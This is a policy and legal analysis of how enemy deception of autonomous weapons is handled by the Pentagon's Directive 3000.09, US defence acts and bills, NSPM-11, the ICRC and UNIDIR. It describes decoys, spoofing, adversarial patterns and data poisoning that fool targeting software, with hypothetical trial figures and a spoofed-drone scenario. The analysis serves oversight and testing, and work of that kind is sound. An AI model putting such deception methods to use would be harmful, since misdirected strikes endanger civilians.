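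### Should armed forces copy it?

Defence officials have good reasons to be wary of civilian rules, the most obvious being secrecy. If a published report revealed that a certain painted pattern fools a munition 60% of the time, the enemy would know what to paint. But a ministry can classify the patterns and test results and still publish who runs the tests and what happens after a failure. Some secrecy even improves the test. If the developers know which dummies the red team will use, they can train the software to reject those, and it may pass while remaining vulnerable to others.

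Publishing the threshold would also give an enemy some information. An enemy who knew the limit was 5% could work out that a munition that barely passed would attack about one dummy in 20. That would help somewhat with planning, but much less than knowing which dummy works best. Publishing the list of tested threats is probably more dangerous, because an enemy could see what the testers left out. But if the threshold is secret, the public cannot tell whether it is strict. Security-cleared outsiders could, so access for an auditor or committee matters more for weapons than for most products.

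Work warned that compulsory supervision might push commanders towards less precise weapons, and a fixed limit could also have this effect. A ministry can allow for this by setting the limit relative to the weapon being replaced, as long as that weapon faces the same tests.

Threats can change faster than the rules written to address them. The EU started work on a robustness standard more than three years after asking for standards, while an army can put up a new kind of dummy overnight. Any list of threats in a treaty or directive will soon be out of date. The treaty or directive can instead require a current list and name the office that maintains it, so that the list can change without amending the text.

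Test results also go out of date. The draft cybersecurity standard has a clause on "life cycle triggers" for testing, and a military version could require new tests whenever the developers retrain the software or the munition strikes a decoy in combat. The most important trigger would be the loss of an intact munition to the enemy. Tests designed for an attacker with no knowledge of the software would no longer be a good guide once enemy engineers had a copy to practise on.

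## Unintended engagements in US Directive 3000.09

Both editions of Directive 3000.09, from November 2012 and January 2023, have the same stated purpose, which is to make failures that could cause unintended engagements both rarer and less harmful. In an unintended engagement, a weapon uses force against something nobody meant to attack. In the directive, enemy deception is one of many causes of such failures.

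The Department of Defense defines failure broadly, as any actual or perceived loss of intended functionality. Its list of causes includes enemy cyber-attacks, infiltration of the supply chain, and "jamming, spoofing, decoys, other enemy countermeasures or actions". The 2012 list is almost identical. These causes extend beyond cybersecurity, which is often used as the category for all enemy interference. For example, a munition that dives at a heated dummy launcher has failed under the directive, even though nobody hacked it. The directive doesn't name adversarial examples or data poisoning, but a painted adversarial pattern is clearly an enemy countermeasure, and poisoned training data would probably count as supply-chain infiltration.

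An unintended engagement is force used against people or objects that "commanders or operators did not intend to be the targets". The term also covers collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. The farmyard strike qualifies if the munition chose the dummy by itself. It less clearly qualifies if an operator selected the dummy on a screen, believing it to be a launcher. On a literal reading, the operator intended to hit that object, so a trick that fools both the person and the machine produces an intended engagement. The drafters presumably didn't want this result, and a reviewer could avoid it by asking what the operator thought the object was. But under the current wording, a mistaken strike could still fall outside the directive's central category because a human approved it.

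### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The Pentagon played down the 2023 revision. Its official announcement, *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023), said that the core of the directive "remains unchanged". That is true of its structure, but several smaller changes from the Department of Defense's 2012 text affect what a weapon must withstand.

| Subject | 2012 edition | 2023 edition |
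|---|---|---|
| What testing and training must achieve | They "will ensure" that weapons work as anticipated | They "will provide sufficient confidence" of it |
| The opponent | "Adaptive adversaries" | Adaptive adversaries "taking realistic and practicable countermeasures" |
| Limits on an engagement | A timeframe | A timeframe, a geographic area and other constraints |
| If the weapon can't keep to the limits | End the engagement or "seek" operator input | End the engagement or "obtain" operator input |
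| Interference by outsiders | "Loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | "Unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" |
| What minimizing failure means | No explanation | Reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" |
| AI | No separate rule | AI must be resilient "against adversarial attacks and spoofing" |

The change from "ensure" to "sufficient confidence" is more realistic, because no test can ensure that a weapon will work against an enemy who keeps inventing new tricks. It also makes it harder for a reviewer to show that the standard was not met, since officials can still have sufficient confidence in a weapon that sometimes fails. Under the 2012 wording, a single bad strike would have shown that the measures fell short.

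Under the phrase "realistic and practicable", testers don't have to imagine an all-powerful enemy, and they have a good reason to include plywood dummies, which any army can build. But a project manager could also call an awkward attack impracticable and leave it out of the trials. That decision would be hard to dispute for adversarial patterns, since DARPA acknowledges that nobody has demonstrated such attacks in operational settings.

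The new wording on interference is broader than the 2012 wording, which addressed an enemy taking control of the weapon. Jamming and spoofing don't strictly do that. But jamming a link does interfere with the weapon's operation, and placing a decoy in its path arguably does too.

According to the sentence on acceptable levels, minimizing failure doesn't require removing every risk, which would mean not attacking at all. This is sensible, because a weapon could otherwise meet the duty by never firing. However, it turns a duty to minimize into a duty to reach an acceptable level, which the directive doesn't specify. It also narrows the duty to unintended engagements, so only the separate requirement that weapons "function as anticipated" covers a munition that flies past a hidden tank.

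The change from "seek" to "obtain" closes a small gap. Under the 2012 wording, a jammed weapon could arguably have sent a request for input that nobody received and then continued the engagement. Now it must receive input or stop. But the rule works only if the weapon can detect that it has gone outside its limits, and a munition with spoofed navigation can't.

### Judgment as a remedy or as a separate duty

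The directive's policy section opens with the clause on "appropriate levels of human judgment" and lists the requirements for testing, robustness and clear controls as numbered points beneath it. This order suggests that robustness is meant to support human judgment. A commander who sends a munition to a closed stretch of sea has made a judgment about the use of force, but if an enemy can steer the munition elsewhere, that judgment no longer determines what it hits.

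Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) takes the opposite view of the relationship, listing hacking and unintended engagement among the weaknesses of autonomous weapons and presenting the judgment clause as the Pentagon's attempt to deal with them. Parts of the directive support this. Operators of a supervised weapon must be able to intervene "in the event of a weapon system failure", and failure includes spoofing and decoys. Training must cover the weapon's limitations "as a result of possible adversary actions", which suggests that operators are expected to respond to them.

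Still, the directive does not claim that a person would notice the deception, and it lists human error first among the causes of failure. The senior review treats human judgment and protection against failure as separate requirements. A weapon therefore needs both a design that is hard to fool and a supervisor or commander, and neither can replace the other.

The directive exempts a weapon from that senior review if an operator selects its targets, or if an operator supervises it while it defends a ship, base or vehicle against incoming objects. In these cases the directive does accept human control in place of extra scrutiny. The Patriot batteries of 2003 would probably be exempt today on one of these grounds. Their crews had the authority to prevent both shootdowns but did not do so.

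### The senior review

Three officials must approve a non-exempt autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the one for research and engineering. Each stage has seven checks.

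The officials must consider enemy action at both stages. Before development, they must verify that plans exist to test the weapon under realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions". The standard of testing must reflect how much harm an unintended engagement or outside interference could do, so a munition for use near towns should face harder tests than one for use over empty sea. Before fielding, they verify that the tests have assessed performance under those conditions, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, and that a system exists to monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings and data.

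The fielding check on adversary actions requires an assessment but doesn't specify what the result must be. A trial in which the munition dived at dummies on 60% of passes would meet that requirement. Officials would presumably still refuse the weapon under the general requirement for sufficient confidence, and in the directive's flow chart a refusal leads to the instruction "Do not develop or field the system."

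The directive also requires a new review for a modified version of an approved weapon if its makers now expect substantially different countermeasures from an enemy. This rule deals better with an adapting enemy than the EU AI Act's exemption for older products, which lasts until their design changes significantly. But it seems to apply only to modified weapons. If the enemy invents a new decoy and the weapon stays the same, the directive relies on monitoring to show that more testing is necessary.

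Just Security describes a case that tests the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a formation of tanks that reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier, and the formation scatters before the swarm arrives. The directive doesn't make clear whether the swarm may then search for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. Scattering is an ordinary reaction to an attack, so the enemy could cause an exempt weapon to carry out a kind of search that no senior official has reviewed, without using any electronics.

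The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 edition did not allow a waiver of the legal review. The 2023 edition dropped that exception, although another paragraph still requires legal reviews. The waiver doesn't cover the directive's testing rules, which apply to exempt weapons too. A weapon fielded under a waiver therefore still formally needs tests against an adaptive enemy, but none of the three officials has to confirm that the tests took place.

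Congress has gradually asked for more information about this. According to *The NDAA*, an analysis of the annual defence authorisation acts by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), the 2026 act gives the Pentagon 30 days to report a waiver to the defence committees. The notice must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex, and must describe the weapon, the reason for the waiver and how long it should last. The analysis recommends requiring another notice when the Pentagon extends a waiver, since an open-ended one could otherwise run for years unnoticed.

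Little is public about the reviews. In March 2019, more than six years after the first edition, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). In August 2023 a senior defence official told the outlet that the department had "started that process" under the new edition but that the details were classified. A spokesperson later declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. The defence committees should know more, because the 2025 act requires annual reports to them, until the end of 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service.

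The 2019 answer could mean that nobody had proposed an autonomous weapon of the relevant kind, or that the armed services had designed their weapons to fit the exemptions. Either way, there is no evidence from the first six years of how strictly officials would apply the checks, and the public record since then doesn't show whether a review has ever stopped a weapon.

### Who sets the standard

The directive assigns particular offices to write precise requirements, so its drafters evidently understood that the text itself lacked them. The research under secretary oversees standards and metrics for developmental testing, research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy, and "concrete, testable requirements" for every part of a weapon that doesn't use AI. For AI, the under secretary and the Pentagon's chief AI officer work together on testable requirements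 for applying the department's 2020 ethical principles.

The test rules for AI are partly circular, because trials must verify that the AI is "robust according to design requirements", and the service that wants the weapon usually sets those requirements. If they cover fog, dust and sensor noise but not dummy targets, the recognition software can meet them all and the weapon can still dive at a dummy launcher. The directive's broader requirement to test against adaptive adversaries should expose the omission, if somebody checks the design requirements against it.

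The directive does best on the testability question of whether the threat is named. It lists jamming, spoofing, decoys and cyber-attack, and its rule on AI adds adversarial attacks, but it sets no measure or threshold.

The directive assigns testing and evaluation to several offices. The armed services run the trials, the under secretary for research and engineering evaluates developmental testing, and the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation judges whether a weapon has met the standards for trials under realistic conditions, including enemy action. The director is independent of the services but evaluates only weapons under the office's oversight, so a service may be evaluating its own trials of a cheap drone that falls outside it.

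The senior review can block the fielding of a weapon that fails testing. Weapons exempt from that review go through ordinary acquisition procedures, where the consequences of a poor result against decoys are less definite. The defence committees learn about waivers, approvals and deployments, but not necessarily test results, and the public learns almost nothing.

If the developers of the munition that dives at dummies on 8% of passes never tested it against a dummy, the three officials would have clear grounds to refuse it, because the directive's definition of failure includes decoys and the tests must include possible adversary actions. If the developers did test it and reported the 8%, the officials could approve or refuse it, and either decision would comply with the directive. The directive requires trials against an enemy's likely tricks, and compliance with that duty can be checked,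 but the officials decide how well the weapon has to do in them.

Testing after a weapon is modified also depends more on discretion than it used to. The 2012 directive required new tests whenever a system's operating state changed, for example because of machine learning. The 2023 edition requires such tests "as directed by" the operational test director, although the Congressional Research Service still reads the directive as requiring them after every such change. The director therefore needs enough staff to notice which changes matter. The Pentagon's latest budget request proposed cutting the budget of the director's office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

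### AI security in the defence acts

The 2026 defence authorisation act names some threats that the directive only implies. Section 1513 requires the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI systems that covers data poisoning, adversarial tampering and insider threats, and to apply it to contractors through procurement rules or similar measures. This would help protect the images used to train a munition's recognition model. It would do little against a dummy target in a farmyard, because an enemy can place one there without access to a contractor's computers.

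Section 1533 is broader but looser. It requires a standard framework by June 2027 for assessing the AI models the Pentagon uses, including their performance and security, and assessments of all major systems by January 2028. Basumallik and colleagues point out that Congress set no performance thresholds. It also defined a major system as one with at least 500 department users a year, which may suit office software better than weapons. A recognition model inside a munition that only a few specialist crews operate could have too few users to qualify, even if it could do serious damage.

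The act tells the Pentagon to weigh the benefits of security rules for contractors against how much the rules would slow AI down. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already favored speed in a January 2026 strategy memo. Basumallik and colleagues quote its statement that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". They expect Congress may have to press the department to take adversarial tampering seriously.

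### The 2026 rewrite

NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026, required an updated directive by 3 September. No new text appears to have become public by early December, so the 2023 wording is still the latest available.

The White House wants the updated directive to keep pace with AI, respect the chain of command and fit the memorandum's wider policy. That policy includes "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and making AI "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The order to update the directive doesn't mention human judgment. The closest term is "controllability", which the memorandum defines as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A weapon might meet that definition even if its supervisor could correct it only after its first wrong strike.

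NSPM-11 defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, including "outside intended operating conditions". This covers enemy interference but doesn't mention it, so a tester could satisfy the definition by testing only in bad weather. The memorandum also requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary has the capability to "disable or degrade" an AI system on which American personnel depend. Taken literally, this is too strict to help agencies choose between weapons with radio links, because an enemy with a strong enough jammer can degrade any of them.

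The memorandum also ordered standard methods for testing AI to be ready within 120 days, by 3 October. The Pentagon must produce its share through the director of the National Security Agency. The agency specializes in communications intelligence and cybersecurity, which makes it a natural choice for data links and poisoned software. It is less obviously suited to deciding how many dummy launchers a munition should face in tests. Officials may classify the results.

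In a letter to Hegseth dated 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) objected to the speed of the rewrite partly because of enemy manipulation. He argued that an ally might restrict or end American access to its bases and airspace after an autonomous weapon killed its civilians or soldiers. Adversaries would then have a reason to cause such an incident. This strengthens the argument that enemies would want to redirect weapons as well as evade them, since a single wrong strike could be worth more to an enemy than a destroyed launcher. Gallego gives no example of an adversary trying this, and asks whether the Pentagon has assessed the possibility.

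In response to such worries, a Pentagon official told NOTUS for its article *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop". If the official meant that a person approves each strike, this was the same mistake Colonel Pelini made in 2021, since neither edition of the directive requires such approval. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 edition at the Pentagon, was fairly relaxed about the update when he spoke to NOTUS, because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He still thought it would be useful for Congress to write the human role into law.

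### Proposals in Congress

Several bills would do that, and the most detailed comes from Democratic Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed. The U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026) would turn much of the directive into law. It ties judgment to failure more explicitly than the directive does, by sorting weapons according to the level of human judgment "required to mitigate risks" to people. One level covers weapons that would pose little or no risk if they failed, and the other covers the rest. Oddly, the definitions of these levels describe how dangerous the weapon is without specifying what the person must do.

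The bill would make the operational test director responsible for ensuring that weapons work against adaptive adversaries, and approvals would expire after three years. Expiry is a simple safeguard against enemies who learn, because it prompts a new review even if nobody has noticed a new trick. But the statutory testing duty covers only weapons subject to the bill's general policy, which exempts operator-supervised missile defences. The duty would apparently not cover a modern equivalent of the Patriot, although the directive still requires exempt weapons to be tested.

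Another exemption in the U.S. Senate bill would let the Pentagon use a weapon without continuous human monitoring if the secretary found it "safer and more reliable" for the task than supervised alternatives, and if no defence committee objected within 30 days. This comes close to a direct comparison of weapons with and without supervision, and it treats supervision as something to be justified by its results. But the exemption doesn't require both weapons to face the same decoys and false signals, so the comparison could favour a weapon that is very reliable only when nobody is trying to fool it.

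The Senate Armed Services Committee put a similar framework into its draft of the 2027 defence act in June. According to the Arms Control Association, the draft would require ways to intervene, fail-safe mechanisms for manual control and records of how a weapon selected its targets. It would also create a store of data on failures and near misses. Those records could help investigators recognise a successful deception, which often leaves no sign of a break-in. The Senate withdrew a motion to take up the bill on 23 July (BillTrack50, 2026). The House committee's draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy, with procedures to identify who authorises, supervises and ends each use of force.

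A separate House bill deals more directly with false information. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that, for the first five years, commanders would have to check AI-generated targets against a source that doesn't use AI. This requirement would extend to the decision-support software that the directive leaves out, and the second source resembles the independent information that makes supervisors better at catching deception. But a source without AI could still rely on the same heat image as the software, so it wouldn't necessarily be independent. Requiring the second source to use a different sensor or vantage point would do more against decoys, whether or not AI was involved.

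The committee's draft would also set up a command for robotic and autonomous systems. According to a summary by the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, the commander would be the main operational test authority for such systems. Hegseth announced his own plan for an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that it should begin operating by October 2027 and that its mission is to build uncrewed weapons rapidly and at scale. The planners intend to discuss its legal powers with Congress by the end of December. If no legislation follows, the secretary can delegate existing powers. If the new command receives the testing role in the Senate draft, the people under pressure to field drones quickly would also test whether an enemy can fool those drones.

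## Unpredictability in the Red Cross case for limits on autonomous weapons

Under the Pentagon's directive, officials decide how well a weapon must perform against an enemy. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) starts instead from what the person who activates the weapon can foresee. In May 2021 the ICRC (2021) recommended a treaty ban on what it calls unpredictable autonomous weapons, those whose effects "cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted and explained". Hacking and spoofing play a fairly small part in its case, even though an enemy who can fool a weapon makes its effects harder to predict.

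### Surroundings, software and the enemy

The ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which draws on a meeting with outside experts, gives the fullest technical treatment of unpredictability. It separates reliability, or how often a system fails, from predictability, or how well people can tell what it will do in given circumstances. An anti-personnel landmine can be reliable and, in a narrow sense, predictable, because it explodes whenever something heavy enough presses on it. In a broader sense it is highly unpredictable, because the soldier who lays it doesn't know who will step on it or when.

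This broader unpredictability comes from the weapon's surroundings and affects every autonomous weapon to some degree. The user of a loitering munition that attacks a certain type of radar may know exactly how the weapon works, but not which radar it will find or whether a family lives next door. Limits on where and for how long the weapon operates reduce this uncertainty.

Machine learning adds uncertainty about how the weapon itself works. Developers may not know what the software has learned, and some systems keep learning after deployment. Simpler software avoids much of this problem.

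Enemy manipulation of the weapon is arguably a separate source of uncertainty, but the ICRC doesn't classify it as one. Its 2019 paper says only that vulnerability to spoofing "amplifies the core problems of predictability and reliability". The distinction matters because the usual remedies for unpredictability work less well against an enemy. A small search area can still contain a decoy, and simple software may even be easier to fool. If a munition attacks anything with a hot engine of a certain size, its user can predict its behaviour very well, but an enemy can predict it too and use a heater as a decoy.

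### From foresight to legality

In its 2025 legal paper, the ICRC argues that the duties of distinction, proportionality and precaution all depend on foresight. It treats each possible strike as an attack that begins when a person activates the weapon, so it wants commanders to judge every one in advance. It acknowledges that views differ on when an attack begins.

A commander who doesn't know what could trigger a strike can't meet these duties. If the commander doesn't know whether civilian lorries will match the target profile, the attack isn't being directed at a military objective, and the ICRC compares this to "blind firing". Estimating the civilian harm from a strike also requires some idea of where and when it will happen. This uncertainty makes it hard to choose precautions too. If another feasible weapon would let a person intervene and spare civilians, the duty of precaution may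 require the commander to use it.

According to the ICRC, a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, and therefore unlawful, if users can't foresee its effects in the circumstances it is meant for. If the effects are unforeseeable only in a particular setting, using the weapon there would be an indiscriminate attack, but using it elsewhere could still be lawful.

Commanders need to account only for changes that are "reasonably foreseeable". This standard fairly clearly covers dummy launchers, because armies use them all the time, but it much less clearly covers an adversarial pattern that nobody has seen before.

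### Where hacking and spoofing appear

The ICRC's 2019 paper discusses manipulation at some length. It describes researchers who made image software classify a 3-D printed turtle as a rifle, and warns that such problems would be "exponentially worse" in war, where users should assume that the enemy is constantly trying to fool the weapon. It suggests that a person checking a live video feed might help somewhat, but notes that adversarial images may fool people too. The paper's conclusions discuss opaque software, bias and complex environments but do not mention spoofing, although the ICRC kept the sentence about spoofing in the short version it submitted to the UN talks.

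The section on unpredictability in the ICRC's 2021 position does not mention enemy manipulation. Elsewhere in the background paper, the ICRC lists resistance to jamming and hacking among the benefits that proponents claim for autonomy. It also warns that a hacker could make a remote-controlled weapon start firing by itself.

The ICRC's 2024 *Submission on Autonomous Weapon Systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, which sets out proposals for a treaty, says that users must understand "any risk of error or malfunction". The proposed prohibitions and restrictions don't mention the enemy.

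In its 2025 legal paper, the ICRC returns to manipulation, saying that hacking, spoofing and other countermeasures help make autonomous weapons "inherently less reliable" in war than in peacetime. It says commanders must understand the risk of tampering, including adversarial attacks, and how the weapon would react to deception. This is the closest the ICRC comes to a legal duty concerning manipulation. But the paper's final recommendations again mention only error and malfunction.

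Neither of the ICRC's 2026 papers mentions hacking or spoofing. In June, *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* attributed growing unpredictability to AI, particularly "non-deterministic" AI, which can respond differently to the same input. In August, *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* supported the UN draft's requirements for predictability and realistic testing.

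The ICRC's case depends very little on anything the enemy does. Its argument about unpredictability rests mainly on the fact that users don't choose the specific target, and it makes a separate ethical argument about machines killing people. The ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018) had already based the need for human control on ethics as well as law. A government that cites the ICRC to show that hacking makes human control necessary therefore overstates the ICRC's position. It could more fairly cite the ICRC for the view that commanders must know how their weapons react to deception.

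### A weapon that is predictable except under attack

Suppose a munition that searches for mobile launchers has flown past thousands of farm vehicles in trials without misidentifying any, but dives at heated dummy launchers on 60% of passes. The ICRC's 2024 wording would require users to be able to predict how it will function "in any normal or expected circumstances of use". Enemy deception is normal in war, so the developers couldn't exclude the dummies as an unusual case.

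If nobody had tested the munition against dummies, its users couldn't predict how it would react to them, and it would probably fall under the ban. Once the developers have measured the 60%, users know it is easy to fool, so it is more predictable but no more robust.

Under the proposed ban, however, users must also be able to predict and limit the weapon's effects. A commander who sends the munition over farmland knows that it will attack most dummies but doesn't know which farmyards the enemy will put them in. Over a closed stretch of sea, the munition would probably be the only loss if it attacked a dummy on a raft. The ICRC's approach would therefore rule out using the munition over farmland but might allow it at sea. This seems sensible, but it isn't a robustness requirement, because a weapon that any dummy could fool might still be acceptable where there is nothing to protect.

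A trick that nobody has tested is a harder case, because the commander can't foresee it but can foresee that the enemy will try something. If that expectation were enough to make a weapon unpredictable, the ban would cover almost any weapon that selects targets near civilians. If only specific, known tricks counted, the ban would do nothing about a new one until it had worked at least once. The ICRC's wording doesn't settle which reading is right.

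The enemy may also bear some responsibility. *Is wearing these sunglasses an attack?* (2024), an article in the ICRC's journal, proposes using foreseeable harm to decide when legal responsibility should pass to whoever devised the countermeasure. An enemy who heats a dummy beside an occupied house could easily foresee the harm. But under Additional Protocol I, one side's violations don't release the other from its duties towards civilians, so the commander who launched the munition would still be accountable for the precautions taken.

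### Bans and limits

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict all others. The ban on targeting people has little to do with manipulation, since the ICRC bases it on ethics and on the difficulty of recognising surrender or injury.

The restrictions differ in how well they would contain a deceived weapon:

| Proposed limit | Likely effect if an enemy deceives the weapon |
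|---|---|
| Only targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars | Small, because an enemy can copy their signatures |
| Short duration | Ends the danger even if nobody notices the trick |
| Small area | Keeps strikes away from other places, unless the enemy spoofs the navigation |
| Few engagements | Caps the number of wrong strikes |
| No civilians or civilian objects present | Makes a wrong strike much less likely to harm them, if the weapon stays in the area |
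| Supervision, with the power to intervene and deactivate | Helps if the supervisor recognises the trick in time and can still reach the weapon |

The limit on target types protects much better against accidental errors than against deception. A civilian vehicle is easier to mistake for a requisitioned lorry than for a tank, so a weapon restricted to tanks should make fewer errors. But a tank's distinctive appearance also gives an enemy a clear pattern to copy. Keeping the weapon away from civilians protects better against decoys, because it doesn't depend on the weapon identifying anything correctly.

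The ICRC wants supervision "to the maximum extent feasible". Where users can't intervene in time, it says the weapon must be able to destroy or neutralise itself. In 2019 the ICRC called supervision and the ability to deactivate a weapon "absolute minimum requirements", but warned that they were not a complete solution, partly because people trust machines too much.

In August 2026 the ICRC accepted the UN draft as a sufficient basis for treaty negotiations, but objected that it no longer limited the types of target and did not ban weapons that target people. The ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement issued on 18 November during the CCW's Review Conference, urged states to act immediately to preserve meaningful human control. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the conference's failure to agree on treaty negotiations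 to American and Russian opposition.

### Whether "sufficiently" can be measured

The ICRC gives no threshold for sufficient predictability, and its 2019 paper describes why setting one is difficult. If a self-driving car's software labels an object "94% pedestrian", it isn't clear what that means for predictability, or whether 99.9% would be enough. Testers can't try every possible input, or even know what share of the possible outputs they have covered, so any figure is an estimate. In later papers, the ICRC calls for "a reasonable degree of certainty", which doesn't make the standard much more precise.

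Legal scholars have proposed other standards. The 2020 law article *Machine Learning Weapons* discusses a theory of "reasonable predictability" and then "optimal predictability". Without a measure of predictability, reviewers could argue at length about whether a munition meets either standard.

The ICRC also argues that people can describe the behaviour of complex swarms only through probability distributions based on anticipated inputs, and it doubts that a commander could reasonably foresee their effects. The reliance on probability is a weak objection by itself, because armies also use probabilities to describe where artillery shells will land. The dependence on anticipated inputs is a stronger objection, because an enemy will try to supply inputs that nobody anticipated.

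A ministry could still measure predictability fairly directly by asking trained operators to forecast what a weapon will do in each trial and counting how often they are right. Suppose they forecast 59 of 60 ordinary trials correctly, but only 22 of 40 in which a red team uses decoys and false signals. Their overall score would be 81%, but they would score 98% without an enemy and 55% with one, so a rule could require a minimum score for each group of trials. Operators could correctly forecast that a weapon will be fooled, so the ministry would also need a limit on harmful errors, and somebody would have to decide what scores are high enough.

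### Ordinary uncertainty and weapon reviews

Critics can reply that commanders always face uncertainty. A gunner doesn't know exactly where a shell will land, and a pilot may not know who is inside a building. IHL requires reasonable judgments and feasible precautions, not certainty. Lawyers carrying out the reviews required by Article 36 can already reject a weapon whose effects are too uncertain. The ICRC acknowledged in 2021 that some states think national measures are enough.

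The ICRC answers that the relevant comparison is between people who choose the specific targets of their weapons and people who don't, and that autonomy makes the existing difficulties worse. This is a good reply to the example of the gunner, who has at least chosen where to aim. But the ICRC bases this claim on how the weapons work and offers no failure rates, so it can't show that every autonomous weapon would do worse than the alternative in practice.

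The reply is also weaker against deception, because an enemy can mislead a person who chooses a target too. The ICRC's legal paper illustrates the duty to understand countermeasures with satellite- and laser-guided munitions, which it says are not autonomous weapons. The analogy is fair, but it means the duty isn't specific to autonomous weapons. The difference with autonomous weapons is that nobody checks the specific target after activation.

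The ICRC has a stronger answer on weapon reviews, which it considers essential but insufficient, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires of autonomous weapons. Reviewers also can't judge a weapon unless it is predictable. The ICRC says states must repeat the review if a modification or further machine learning changes how the weapon selects or engages targets. Like the Pentagon's rule on modified weapons, this wouldn't require a new review when the enemy invents a new decoy. A binding limit on using the weapon near civilians, however, would still apply after the enemy had learned to fool the weapon.

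## Data vulnerabilities in the UN disarmament institute's research

The ICRC wants commanders to know how their weapons will react to deception. Research from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) suggests that they often can't know, even after careful testing. UNIDIR is an autonomous institute within the United Nations, based in Geneva, and has studied autonomous weapons since 2013. It briefs diplomats, but its reports give only their authors' views. Its main report on data problems is *Known Unknowns* (2021). Four European governments and Microsoft sponsored the report, and UNIDIR presented it at an online event alongside the GGE's talks that August.

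### Four kinds of bad data

Holland Michel (2021) argues that an autonomous system performs as intended only if the data it collects are complete, relevant, accurate and similar to the data its developers used. *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand 2021), a summary of the institute's research for the GGE, lists the most common problems as incomplete data, low-quality data, false data, and a mismatch between development and deployment.

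Deliberate manipulation most obviously belongs under false data. But an enemy can cause all four problems, as the munition that hunts launchers over farmland illustrates:

| Problem | Possible cause without an enemy | Possible cause with an enemy |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete data | A barn hides half of a vehicle | Soldiers hang netting over half of a launcher |
| Low-quality data | Fog blurs the picture | Smoke blurs the picture |
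| False data | A faulty sensor reports the wrong temperature | A heater warms a dummy launcher |
| Mismatch | Developers trained the software on summer pictures, and it is now winter | The enemy fits its launchers with bodywork the software has never seen |

Because the causes overlap, work on ordinary reliability gives some protection against an enemy. For example, software that copes with fog will probably cope better with smoke. Data poisoning fits the list less well because it corrupts the data used to develop the system, rather than the data the weapon's sensors collect.

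Software can also fail with no enemy involved. According to Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields*, an executive at a sensor company demonstrated a targeting algorithm in October 2020 and boasted that it could tell military vehicles from civilian ones. In the video, the algorithm marked a tree and a person walking through a parking lot as identical targets. A single sales demonstration can't establish an error rate, but it does give reason to be wary of the claims made for such products.

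### Certain to fail, but nobody knows how

In its press release, UNIDIR (2021) quotes Holland Michel as saying that the failure modes of autonomous systems are "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable". A hypothetical example shows how a failure can be both inevitable and unforeseeable. Suppose 20 unusual conditions each make a munition misidentify its target, and each occurs on one flight in 1,000. The chance that a particular condition never occurs in 300 test flights is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, so testers would miss about 15 of the 20. Those 15 would still affect about 1.5% of later flights. The developers could be confident that the munition would sometimes fail in a way they had never seen, but they couldn't predict how.

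Holland Michel considers autonomous systems unique in this respect. That seems too strong, since airliners and power stations have also failed in ways their engineers didn't foresee. His argument also applies better to new adversarial patterns than to dummy launchers, which any ministry can expect and test against.

It is also unclear who is to blame for an unforeseeable failure. Spazian and colleagues reason that members of an armed force couldn't reasonably be held responsible for ignoring a data problem if the weapon's review gave them no specific reason to expect it. Yet everyone knows that all autonomous systems sometimes fail, and that knowledge may itself be a reason to anticipate harm. Spazian and colleagues call this a paradox and don't resolve it. It could discourage ministries from testing, because those that test less have fewer specific warnings on file.

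### A drone that finds no civilians

Holland Michel gave Popular Science the example of a reconnaissance drone that, because of spoofing or bad data, wrongly rates an area as very unlikely to contain civilians. With some invented details, it might happen like this:

1. The enemy parks a real launcher next to a shelter full of villagers, hoping that a strike will kill them and embarrass the other side.
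2. The drone's software estimates civilian presence from body heat and mobile-phone signals. The enemy covers the shelter's roof with insulation and switches off the local phone mast.
3. The drone detects no heat and no phones, and its software reports a 2% chance that civilians are present.
4. An officer has a few minutes before the launcher moves. The officer weighs the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, relying on the 2%, and approves the strike.
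5. The munition hits the launcher exactly as intended and kills people in the shelter.

The munition was robust, and a person approved the strike. Holland Michel points out that soldiers acting on such an assessment might not know it was faulty or have time to check it. Rules that cover only weapons also wouldn't cover the error, because it arose in the drone's software.

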